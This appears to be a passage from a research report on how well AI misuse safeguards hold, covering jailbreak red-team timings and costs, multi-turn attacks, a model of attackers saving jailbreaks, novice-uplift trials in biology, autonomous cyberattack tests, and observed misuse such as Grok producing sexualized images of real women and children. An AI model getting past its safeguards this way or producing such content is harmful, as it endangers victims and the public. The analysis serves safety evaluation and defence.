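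This danger is probably smaller for AI than it was for Instagram. A person cannot easily move their friends and photos to another app, but can put the same question to another chatbot in seconds. Most wrongly refused users might do that instead of learning to jailbreak. The strict company would still lose customers, and it could no longer monitor any dangerous users among them. Fable 5 also had a weaker model answer flagged requests, so a biology student whose request was flagged still got an answer and probably had less reason to look for a jailbreak.

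There is little direct evidence on how people respond to AI refusals. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 participants evaluate 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. How a model responded strongly affected what people thought of it, but their reasons for asking hardly mattered. Partial answers, which gave general information without details that someone could act on, reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The nine models in the study rarely gave such answers, and reward models, which developers use to score responses during training, tended to undervalue them.

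*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes a taxonomy for evaluating refusals, but no published study seems to have tracked how many refused users rephrase the request, leave or switch to another model. Zheng and colleagues measured how users perceive refusals, but a user who dislikes a refusal may still accept it. The Chinese evidence suggests that people with a strong habit and no good alternative are the most likely to look for a way around a refusal.

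A persistent novice might collect partial answers over many weeks and piece them together, much as the attackers did in Brown and colleagues' tests. Partial answers could also make friction less noticeable. This might keep people from learning evasion, but it would be unfair to honest users, because a student who does not know that the model has left something out may think the answer is complete. A company can avoid this by saying that it has omitted some details, but that also tells attackers that details are missing.

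## Tests of how long AI safeguards hold against experts

Researchers know much more about how quickly skilled people can get past AI safeguards than about how ordinary users respond to refusals. AI companies let government red teams attack their systems before and after release, and independent researchers can attack any model they can buy access to.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 trends report compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The experts needed only 10 minutes for the older system, because a publicly known jailbreak worked on it, but they spent more than seven hours on the newer one and had to invent a new jailbreak. The institute attributes the improvement to better safety training, extra monitoring such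 as constitutional classifiers, and faster discovery and repair of weaknesses.

This roughly 40-fold rise compares the time taken to find an existing jailbreak with the time taken to invent one. The older system would have taken longer to break if nobody had published a jailbreak for it. But the red team had six more months of practice when it attacked the newer system, and without that practice it might have needed well over seven hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Xander Davies (2025) called expert time "a pretty rough metric" and said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress.

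The institute eventually broke every system it tested, but the time varied widely:

| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, by type of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

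Developers have often built extra safeguards only for biology, so experts may need hours to jailbreak a model on questions about viruses but only minutes on another subject. The institute also found gaps in the safeguards within individual fields, where models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

In data from a public red-teaming competition, the institute found that more capable models were slightly harder to trick on average, but differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to deliberate investment in safeguards. Greater capability can even help an attacker. For example, if a model understands an obscure language and the weaker model that monitors it does not, the monitor may miss a harmful conversation.

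More recent figures also suggest that safeguards vary more than capability does. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026), a security company's monthly comparison, found in July that the latest flagship models scored between about 38 and 53 percent on capability, while their security scores ranged from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5.

### Random search against expert guidance

The institute timed only experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, came closer to comparing different kinds of attacker. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software that can combine them in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 based on what tends to work.

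They tested these 1,500 attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per field and dropped it from any field where it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 more requests and then on the full set. Timm and colleagues called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one field. Automated graders checked whether each answer was relevant and detailed enough to act on, but not whether it was accurate.

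| July 2026 results | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6 percent of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46 and 2 percent. On average, finding one universal jailbreak would take about 16 random attacks on Grok 4.5, compared with one or two by the expert, and about 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about two. An unskilled attacker with the same software could make up for this large difference in skill with a few hundred dollars.

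An impulsive user has no collection of 67 techniques or program to combine them, so random search doesn't represent a casual adversary. It better represents a persistent novice who got a good toolkit from someone else. The expert-guided attacks understate what a determined adversary could do, because the red-teamer had to spread them evenly over 23 basic approaches and didn't tailor them to any model.

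Where random attacks succeeded more often, expert-guided attacks usually did too. Across the ten combinations of field and model for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively instead of finding new ones. If so, a company could use cheap automated tests to find where skilled attackers are most likely to succeed. But both sets of attacks used the same 67 techniques, so they were likely to expose similar weaknesses. An expert free to invent new techniques might find others.

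### Biology and the graders

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four models, including the two weakest. According to FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field, but the technical report contradicts this for biology. Expert guidance led to ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3.

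Grading errors may account for some of this apparent strength. A human check of 600 sampled answers found that the automated graders had missed about a quarter of the successful attacks overall and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of the successes for every biology jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only 67 percent, below the threshold of 75. Ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold, so the miss rate must have varied between jailbreaks. Still, a jailbreak that worked on 80 percent of biology requests could easily have gone uncounted.

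Grading errors probably do not explain the results for Claude and GPT. People also read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful attacks.

### What the prices mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They also used a more elaborate method to estimate what a budget-conscious attacker would spend to find one. This attacker tries each combination on a few requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and gains little from near-duplicates.

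The estimated cost depends heavily on the method. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the launch statement gives $24, apparently the simple average, while the more elaborate method gives $206. The $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from the elaborate method, so comparing it directly with $58 is misleading. When that method is used for every model, Grok 4.5 cost between $102 and $206 in each field outside biology, and the two strongest models cost at least 68 times as much. The order of the models was the same under every setting Timm and colleagues tried.

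These prices cover only the fees for using the models, not the work of building the toolkit, the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that the figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for it.

### Finding nothing

A search that finds no jailbreak can only establish a minimum for the effort needed to find one. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 do. But if one in 10,000 worked, the full set of more than 100 million combinations would contain at least 10,000 universal jailbreaks, and a random search of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of finding any.

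The minimum of $14,200 also applies only to attackers who search in this way. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, has said that the test was not the hardest possible, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast page *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that learn from a model's responses, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack on constitutional classifiers does learn from responses and cost about $330 to run, so someone who already had it might get past similar safeguards for much less than $14,200.

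Some novices could afford a jailbreak at the minimum cost. That cost is over 14 times the budget of Zhang's radicalized microbiologist, but less than half of the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues' safety case allows for. A criminal group with $50,000 could easily afford it.

### Persistence and newer models

Each of FAR.AI's attacks followed a fixed script, whereas real attackers can change their approach after a refusal. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single requests with longer conversations on 15 models. In longer conversations, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, from 3 to 25 percent for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. But three Amazon models were harder to break in longer conversations, so a company cannot estimate the effect of persistence by multiplying its single-request results by a standard factor.

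OpenAI and Google have released newer models since FAR.AI's tests. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The results below are from November 2026. The last column shows how many attempts an attacker would need for a 50% chance of at least one success in biology, if attempts were independent.

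| Model | Chemical | Biological | Attempts for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 21 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 11 |

These figures are consistent with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, because a few percent of attempts can succeed even if no single jailbreak works on most requests.

Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming competitions with cash prizes. Of the 4,508 participants it counted across 26 models, 1,179 broke at least one model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Participants volunteer because they want to break AI models, and they can keep trying without risking arrest. About three-quarters still failed, so most casual adversaries probably would too, unless a successful participant shared a method with them.

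### From an expert's hours to a novice's

Clymer and colleagues' model takes as an input how long a safeguard would delay real attackers, and it may delay a novice much longer than an expert. In the invented example of the 50-hour safeguard, casual attackers gave up after 20 hours on average. If they needed the same seven hours as the institute's experts to get past the safeguard, it would prevent 30 percent of their successes. If they needed ten times as long, it would prevent 97 percent. For the determined attackers, who averaged 1,000 hours, it would prevent less than 1 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second.

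Nobody has shown that ten is the right multiplier, or that any single multiplier would work. A novice can use a published jailbreak almost as easily as an expert can, so a system that an expert breaks in ten minutes with a known technique may take a novice an afternoon. Many novices might never manage to invent a jailbreak, so the rise from ten minutes to seven hours for an expert could be far more than 40-fold for a novice working alone.

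The advantage disappears if someone shares the new jailbreak and the company does not fix the weakness. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the field. An organized group can also teach its members to jailbreak models. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram does this. Expert time is therefore a better measure of the effort the first attacker needs than of the effort later attackers need.

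Jailbroken models may still give novices good answers, especially if the models are strong. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 28 jailbreaks reduced scores on biology and other science tests by an average of 33.1 percent for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 7.7 percent for the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort.

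### Jailbreaks kept in reserve

Tests and observed attacks may also make safeguards look stronger than they are if skilled attackers hide their best methods. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* makes this argument with a simple model. Using a jailbreak makes the company more likely to discover and repair it, while waiting gives the attacker a more capable AI model to misuse. The attacker has to decide how many months, Δ, to wait:

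```
Expected value of waiting:  U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) · (1 + Δ/τ)
Best time to wait:          Δ* = h/ln 2 − τ   (or zero, if this is negative)
```

Here *h* is the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has a 50 percent chance of still working, and *τ* is the number of months AI capability takes to double. Each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. The essay uses 4.3 months for *τ*, based on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With a half-life of one year, the best wait is 13 months, which makes the jailbreak worth about 1.9 times as much on average as using it immediately. If the half-life is less than three months, the attacker gains the most by using it immediately.

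The model doesn't account for attackers' impatience. The essay cites an estimate that unknown flaws in ordinary software survive for about five years. Under the model, a jailbreak with that half-life would be worth saving for almost seven years. A state intelligence agency might conceivably wait that long, but Zhang's criminal group plans only about a week ahead. The model also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once. Someone who could use it quietly on a small scale might get some value now and still have it later.

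The essay calls it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no documented case. Even if nobody is hiding jailbreaks, past attacks may be a poor guide to future ones. People with the skills to make strong jailbreaks may not have bothered yet because current models are not useful enough to them, and they could start once a better model appears.

Holding back jailbreaks should affect some tests more than others. A criminal has little reason to reveal a valuable jailbreak in a public competition, and a bug bounty like the one for Fable 5 has to pay enough to compete with the value of keeping it secret. The UK AI Security Institute has no such reason to hold back, since it reports its jailbreaks to companies so that they can fix them. Its results should be closer to what a skilled attacker can do.

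Companies can also make saved jailbreaks less valuable, without knowing what they are, by switching to a different kind of classifier or training a new model. An attacker can keep a jailbreak secret but cannot be sure it will work after such a change. Capability doubles every 4.3 months, so if a company's changes gave any unknown jailbreak a half-life of less than three months, attackers would have no incentive to wait.

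## Trials of what AI adds to novices and experts

A safeguard prevents harm only when it blocks someone who would have succeeded with the model's help but failed without it, even with a search engine. Researchers can't run trials on real attackers, but they can give volunteers a harmless task of similar difficulty, let half of them use AI and compare the success rates. The difference is roughly the share of people a perfect safeguard could stop from succeeding. Developers also use such results to decide when a model needs stronger protection.

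### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, held in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, who had little or no laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to work on five tasks. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) stood in for the central steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions. They could try as often as they liked.

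The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what AI adds without that safeguard.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
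| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 62.5% | 79.7% |

AI made no significant difference to the main result. It seems to have helped with growing cells, though the difference in the full sample fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner on average. The researchers broke four tasks into a total of 22 steps, and for all but one of those steps, more of the AI group reached the step.

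So few people finished the central tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. They therefore ran an unplanned analysis that combined results from all five tasks. It suggests that AI multiplied the chance of completing the central tasks by 1.32, with a 95 percent range from 0.69 to 2.35.

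Applied to the internet group's 6.6 percent, this would mean AI enabled about two more novices in every hundred to succeed. The number could be as high as nine, or AI could have made no difference. A perfect safeguard on these models would have stopped only those additional novices, since nearly everyone else would have failed anyway. Two in a hundred matters if a single success could start an epidemic, but it is much less than experts expected. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it. Models of expected harm often rely on expert predictions like these.

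The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one project. But they had at most 156 hours and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, whereas a persistent novice could spend a year on the work and do both.

### Writing a plan and carrying it out

AI helps much more when the task is to write the plan. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The increase in percentage points depends on how many people would succeed with the internet alone. If 10 percent would, 4.7 times the odds would raise the share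 to 34 percent.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found an effect of similar size. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and about 17 percent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is the ratio of the odds. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28 percent and experts without AI scored 22 percent, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

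These large gains are compatible with the laboratory trial, because a person needs more than a good plan. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a feasible plan from 10 to 34 percent, and one in five people with a feasible plan can carry it out. The share who succeed then rises from 2 to about 7 percent. In a trial the size of Hong and colleagues', that would be one or two successes in the group without AI and about five in the group with it, a difference that chance could easily hide.

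The reason so few people finished the laboratory tasks matters for predicting what newer models will do. One explanation is that participants lacked hands-on, tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it's easier to copy a technique after seeing it. But more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that was expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

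Another obstacle was that the models made mistakes. They gave usable instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, and novices could not tell that the advice was wrong. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. A better model might not make the same mistakes, so this obstacle may disappear even if people's manual skills don't improve.

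It is also unclear how much practice with AI helps. In AISI's internal studies, novices with AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between use and success in growing cells, although their margin of error does not rule one out. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because a persistent person will probably both ask more questions and succeed more often. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so many novices were not using the models as well as they could and may do better with experience.

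In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, which suggests that the safeguards were little trouble. But participants answering test questions may never have asked for anything the safeguards were meant to block, and some had experience in testing language models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but false answers might deter attackers better than refusals, which are easy to recognize and may lead a determined user to try another source. False answers would probably fool novices more often than experts. But they would also fool any student whom a classifier had flagged by mistake, and a student who trusted a false answer in a laboratory could get hurt, whereas honest users who are refused at least know to look elsewhere.

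### People with some training

A person with training can ask better questions than a novice and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues think this may be why AI tools sped up the work of trained researchers in other studies but did little for novices in theirs. A trained person can also learn plenty from a model. On AISI's questions about biology experiments that had gone wrong, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 44 percent, and the best models of 2025 scored about 83 percent.

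These comparisons don't measure uplift for experts. Zhang and colleagues' experts worked without AI, so their scores show only how hard the questions were. A trial that measures uplift for experts has to compare trained people with and without AI.

If AI multiplied everyone's odds of success by the same factor, the chance of success would rise most for people with partial skills, such as the radicalized graduate microbiologist in the taxonomy of attackers. If it doubled the odds, for example, a novice's chance would rise from 5 percent to 9.5 percent, a partly skilled person's from 40 percent to 57 percent, and a state-backed team's from 95 percent to about 97 percent. A safeguard that blocked one partly skilled person would therefore prevent more expected harm than one that blocked a complete beginner, but there are far fewer partly skilled people, and their questions look more like ordinary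 research.

### When the model carries out the attack

Trials with volunteers are less important for cyberattacks than for laboratory work. In a laboratory, a model can only advise the person doing the work, but it can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so researchers can give it a goal and see how far it gets alone.

At the end of 2025, AISI reported that models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) then described a much harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI built it with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

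Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs in which the model compromised the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Nobody helped the models during the runs. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. One way a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity is by being able to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support this rating for both Astra models.

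The test made the attack easier than a real one in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the limits that the institute acknowledged:

- The institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards.
- The network had automated defenses but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no passwords or other credentials. In effect, they started like an attacker who already had a foothold.
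- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. That left less to navigate, but also fewer ways in.

The absence of defenders may be the most important of these. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 52 percent on challenges about evading detection, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. On finding and exploiting software flaws, it scored 100 percent, up from Sol's 85 percent. Irregular concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. An alert security team might therefore have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded in Zero Energy. AISI regards its own results as a minimum for what the models can do.

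### Skill and patience for $168

On RAND's scale, the weakest level of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend. That would not hire a skilled hacker for long, but it would cover at least five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, and the median run took less than a day. As models supply more of the skill, an attacker's own expertise matters less, while access to an unguarded model and persistence matter more.

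Getting past safeguards and carrying out an attack both take persistence. If a model works for 15 hours, the user still has to get past the safeguards but no longer has to persevere with the attack itself. This could greatly increase what casual adversaries can do.

To see the size of the change in the invented example of the 50-hour safeguard, suppose the same 10,000 casual and 20 determined attackers now have a model to do the 100-hour task, and each has to spend only one hour on it.

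| | User works for 100 hours | User works for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Casual successes without the safeguard | 67 | 9,512 |
| Casual successes with the safeguard | 5.5 | 781 |
| Determined successes without the safeguard | 18.1 | 20.0 |
| Determined successes with the safeguard | 17.2 | 19.0 |
| Reduction in expected harm, if a determined success counts 100 times as much | 8% | 77% |

The safeguard still blocks 92 percent of casual successes and 5 percent of determined ones. But nearly all casual attackers would now succeed without it, because a model does the hard task that used to make most of them give up even without a safeguard. Stopping them therefore prevents most of the harm, even though each determined success does 100 times as much damage. Keeping jailbreaks from spreading also becomes more important. If a published jailbreak reduced the 50 hours to one, the safeguard would prevent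 only about 4 percent of the harm.

The example understates how much a user would have to contribute. Someone who wants money from a cyberattack has to choose a victim who can pay, collect the money, and avoid arrest, and a novice may be bad at all three. An impulsive user may also have no particular network in mind.

Members of the public also don't get the model that AISI tested. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that accounts it considers higher-risk face stricter limits. If attempts were independent, someone using jailbreaks like those in the tests would need about eight attempts for an even chance of at least one success. But completing an attack takes more than one answer. A model that works on an intrusion for 15 hours has to keep complying throughout, and every step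 gives a monitor another chance to detect the misuse. Safeguards therefore have an advantage in cybersecurity over biology, where one good answer can be useful long after the conversation ends.

AI has done less in biology to let persistence substitute for expertise. A novice with a good plan still has to learn the laboratory work, and very few of Hong and colleagues' participants completed the central tasks in eight weeks. Most casual adversaries would give up in the laboratory anyway, so stopping them prevents less harm in biology. Safeguards there have to hold against people prepared to spend months.

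### How quickly trials go out of date

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 when participants had about two weeks left, so they did most of their work with older models. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem to a lesser degree, since Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their study and only 11 percent of participants used it.

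Cybersecurity tests become outdated at least as quickly. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would have quadrupled in the 16 months after the laboratory trial ended. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the institute expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time it was used. There is no comparable estimate of the rate of progress in hands-on biology, which also depends on how fast people can learn. Still, a result from mid-2025 is better evidence of the minimum that current models add than of the maximum.

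The comparison group goes out of date too, because the other tools available to attackers now include much better open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability, which began with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

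If the lag in biology is similarly short, people can already download models about as capable as those Hong and colleagues tested. A new trial of a closed model would then need a comparison group that can use the best open-weight model as well as the internet. If that group had only the internet, the trial would overstate how much harm the closed model's safeguards could prevent, because some of the people they blocked could get the same help from an open-weight model with no working safeguards.

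## Misuse observed in deployed AI systems

Evidence of how many people want to misuse AI models, and who they are, comes from published conversations, counts of what a chatbot produced, and cases that AI companies disclose after banning the users involved. Trials can measure what a model adds to a person's abilities, but they can't measure either of these.

### Two million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public datasets into one of 2,224,629 chatbot conversations. Most came from the general public. The rest came from two red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacking conference and from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their own conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers labeled 36,288 conversations as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 as unsuccessful ones.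 By that count, about 5 percent of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and about a third of the attempts worked.

They then compared about 104,000 of the conversations on measures of complexity such as length, vocabulary and readability. The jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary conversations. Length showed one of the largest differences, but a user's message in a successful jailbreak would be longer than one in an ordinary conversation only about 60 percent of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that users are stuck at a fairly low level of complexity and that defenders are outpacing them.

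The similarity between the groups is what one would expect if nearly all misusers were casual adversaries, but it could also result from the labels, which depend on toxic language rather than on what the user wanted. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the chatbot's words as toxic, as a failed jailbreak if only the user's words were toxic, and as normal otherwise. Under these rules, a rude reply to a user who swears is a successful jailbreak, and a polite request for help with a nerve agent is normal even if the chatbot helps. Skilled attackers often disguise dangerous requests as ordinary work, so many of their conversations would end up in the normal group.

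The complexity measures also describe the text, not the effort behind it. Someone may have spent weeks devising a short message, or copied it from a forum in a few seconds.

The data are also old, dating from around 2023 and 2024, when models could do much less for a criminal than they can now. Only one dataset covers a long enough period to show a trend. In it, the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of a model update, while users' language hardly changed. The study is decent evidence that many people are offensive to chatbots in unsophisticated ways, but weak evidence about fraud, hacking or weapons.

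### Grok and the undressed photographs

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to alter real photographs of women and children, for example by removing their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that it did so in nine days.

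The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This total also covers men and children, so it is closer to the first one than it looks. The center's estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to Newswav.

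The 3 million figure is based on 12,995 images in the sample, so its sampling error should be small. The figure for children is based on only about 100 images, and with sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in sorting the images, which the center did with the help of AI, could matter more than sampling error. Both figures count images rather than victims, and one person may appear in many images.

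X limited Grok's image feature to paying users on January 9 and added technical restrictions on undressing people on January 14. But the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs after that, so a user blocked on X could easily switch to it. Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026). The research center's count of sexualized images ends at about the time of X's first restriction, so it does not measure how many images the restrictions prevented.

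Most of these users seem to have been casual, since a request took only one sentence and people posted it publicly on a social network. The estimates do not include the number of users, though, so a small group of enthusiasts may have made a large share of the images.

Safeguards against casual users matter for this kind of harm because each image of a real person can hurt someone, and an image made by a determined user is not vastly more harmful than one made by a casual user. If refusals had stopped 90 percent of the sexualized images, there would have been about 2.7 million fewer in 11 days, even if every determined user had found a way around them. The same refusals might do nothing to prevent an epidemic, so a company that judged its safeguards only by their effect on catastrophes would overlook this benefit.

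About 65 percent of the images that Grok made in those 11 days were sexualized, while 5 percent of the conversations that Creo and colleagues studied contained toxic language from the user. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that how much casual misuse occurs depends heavily on how easy a product makes it.

### Whom the companies report catching

People like Grok's users hardly appear in the threat reports that AI companies publish about misuse by accounts they have banned. OpenAI described 12 operations in four reports in 2026: seven in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), two in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), one in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August), and two in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October).

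| Apparent origin | Operations | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| China | 4 | Influence campaigns, approaches to US officials |
| Russia | 4 | Influence campaigns |
| Cambodian scam networks | 2 | Romance fraud, fake law firms |
| Iran | 1 | Influence campaign |
| Several countries, partly for hire | 1 | Comments defending an alleged cult leader |

None of the 12 was an impulsive user or a novice working alone. An origin in Russia or China does not prove government control. The clearest link to a government in the February report was a user associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort had at least hundreds of staff and also ran Chinese AI models on its own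 computers. Such displacement is rarely observed directly, and OpenAI saw it only because the user came back.

Members of an organized group may have little skill themselves. In another operation that probably came from China, a user who claimed to be a novice programmer asked for simple instructions for swapping faces in live video. Workers in one of the Cambodian networks, which probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, sometimes identified themselves as scammers, including one who gave that as their occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. A novice in such a network does not need much money or persistence, because the employer supplies both.

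Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propagandists and politically motivated individuals. These categories overlap. One Chinese-speaking espionage group, which targeted about fifty organizations, included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic cautions that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all misuse comes from states or criminals.

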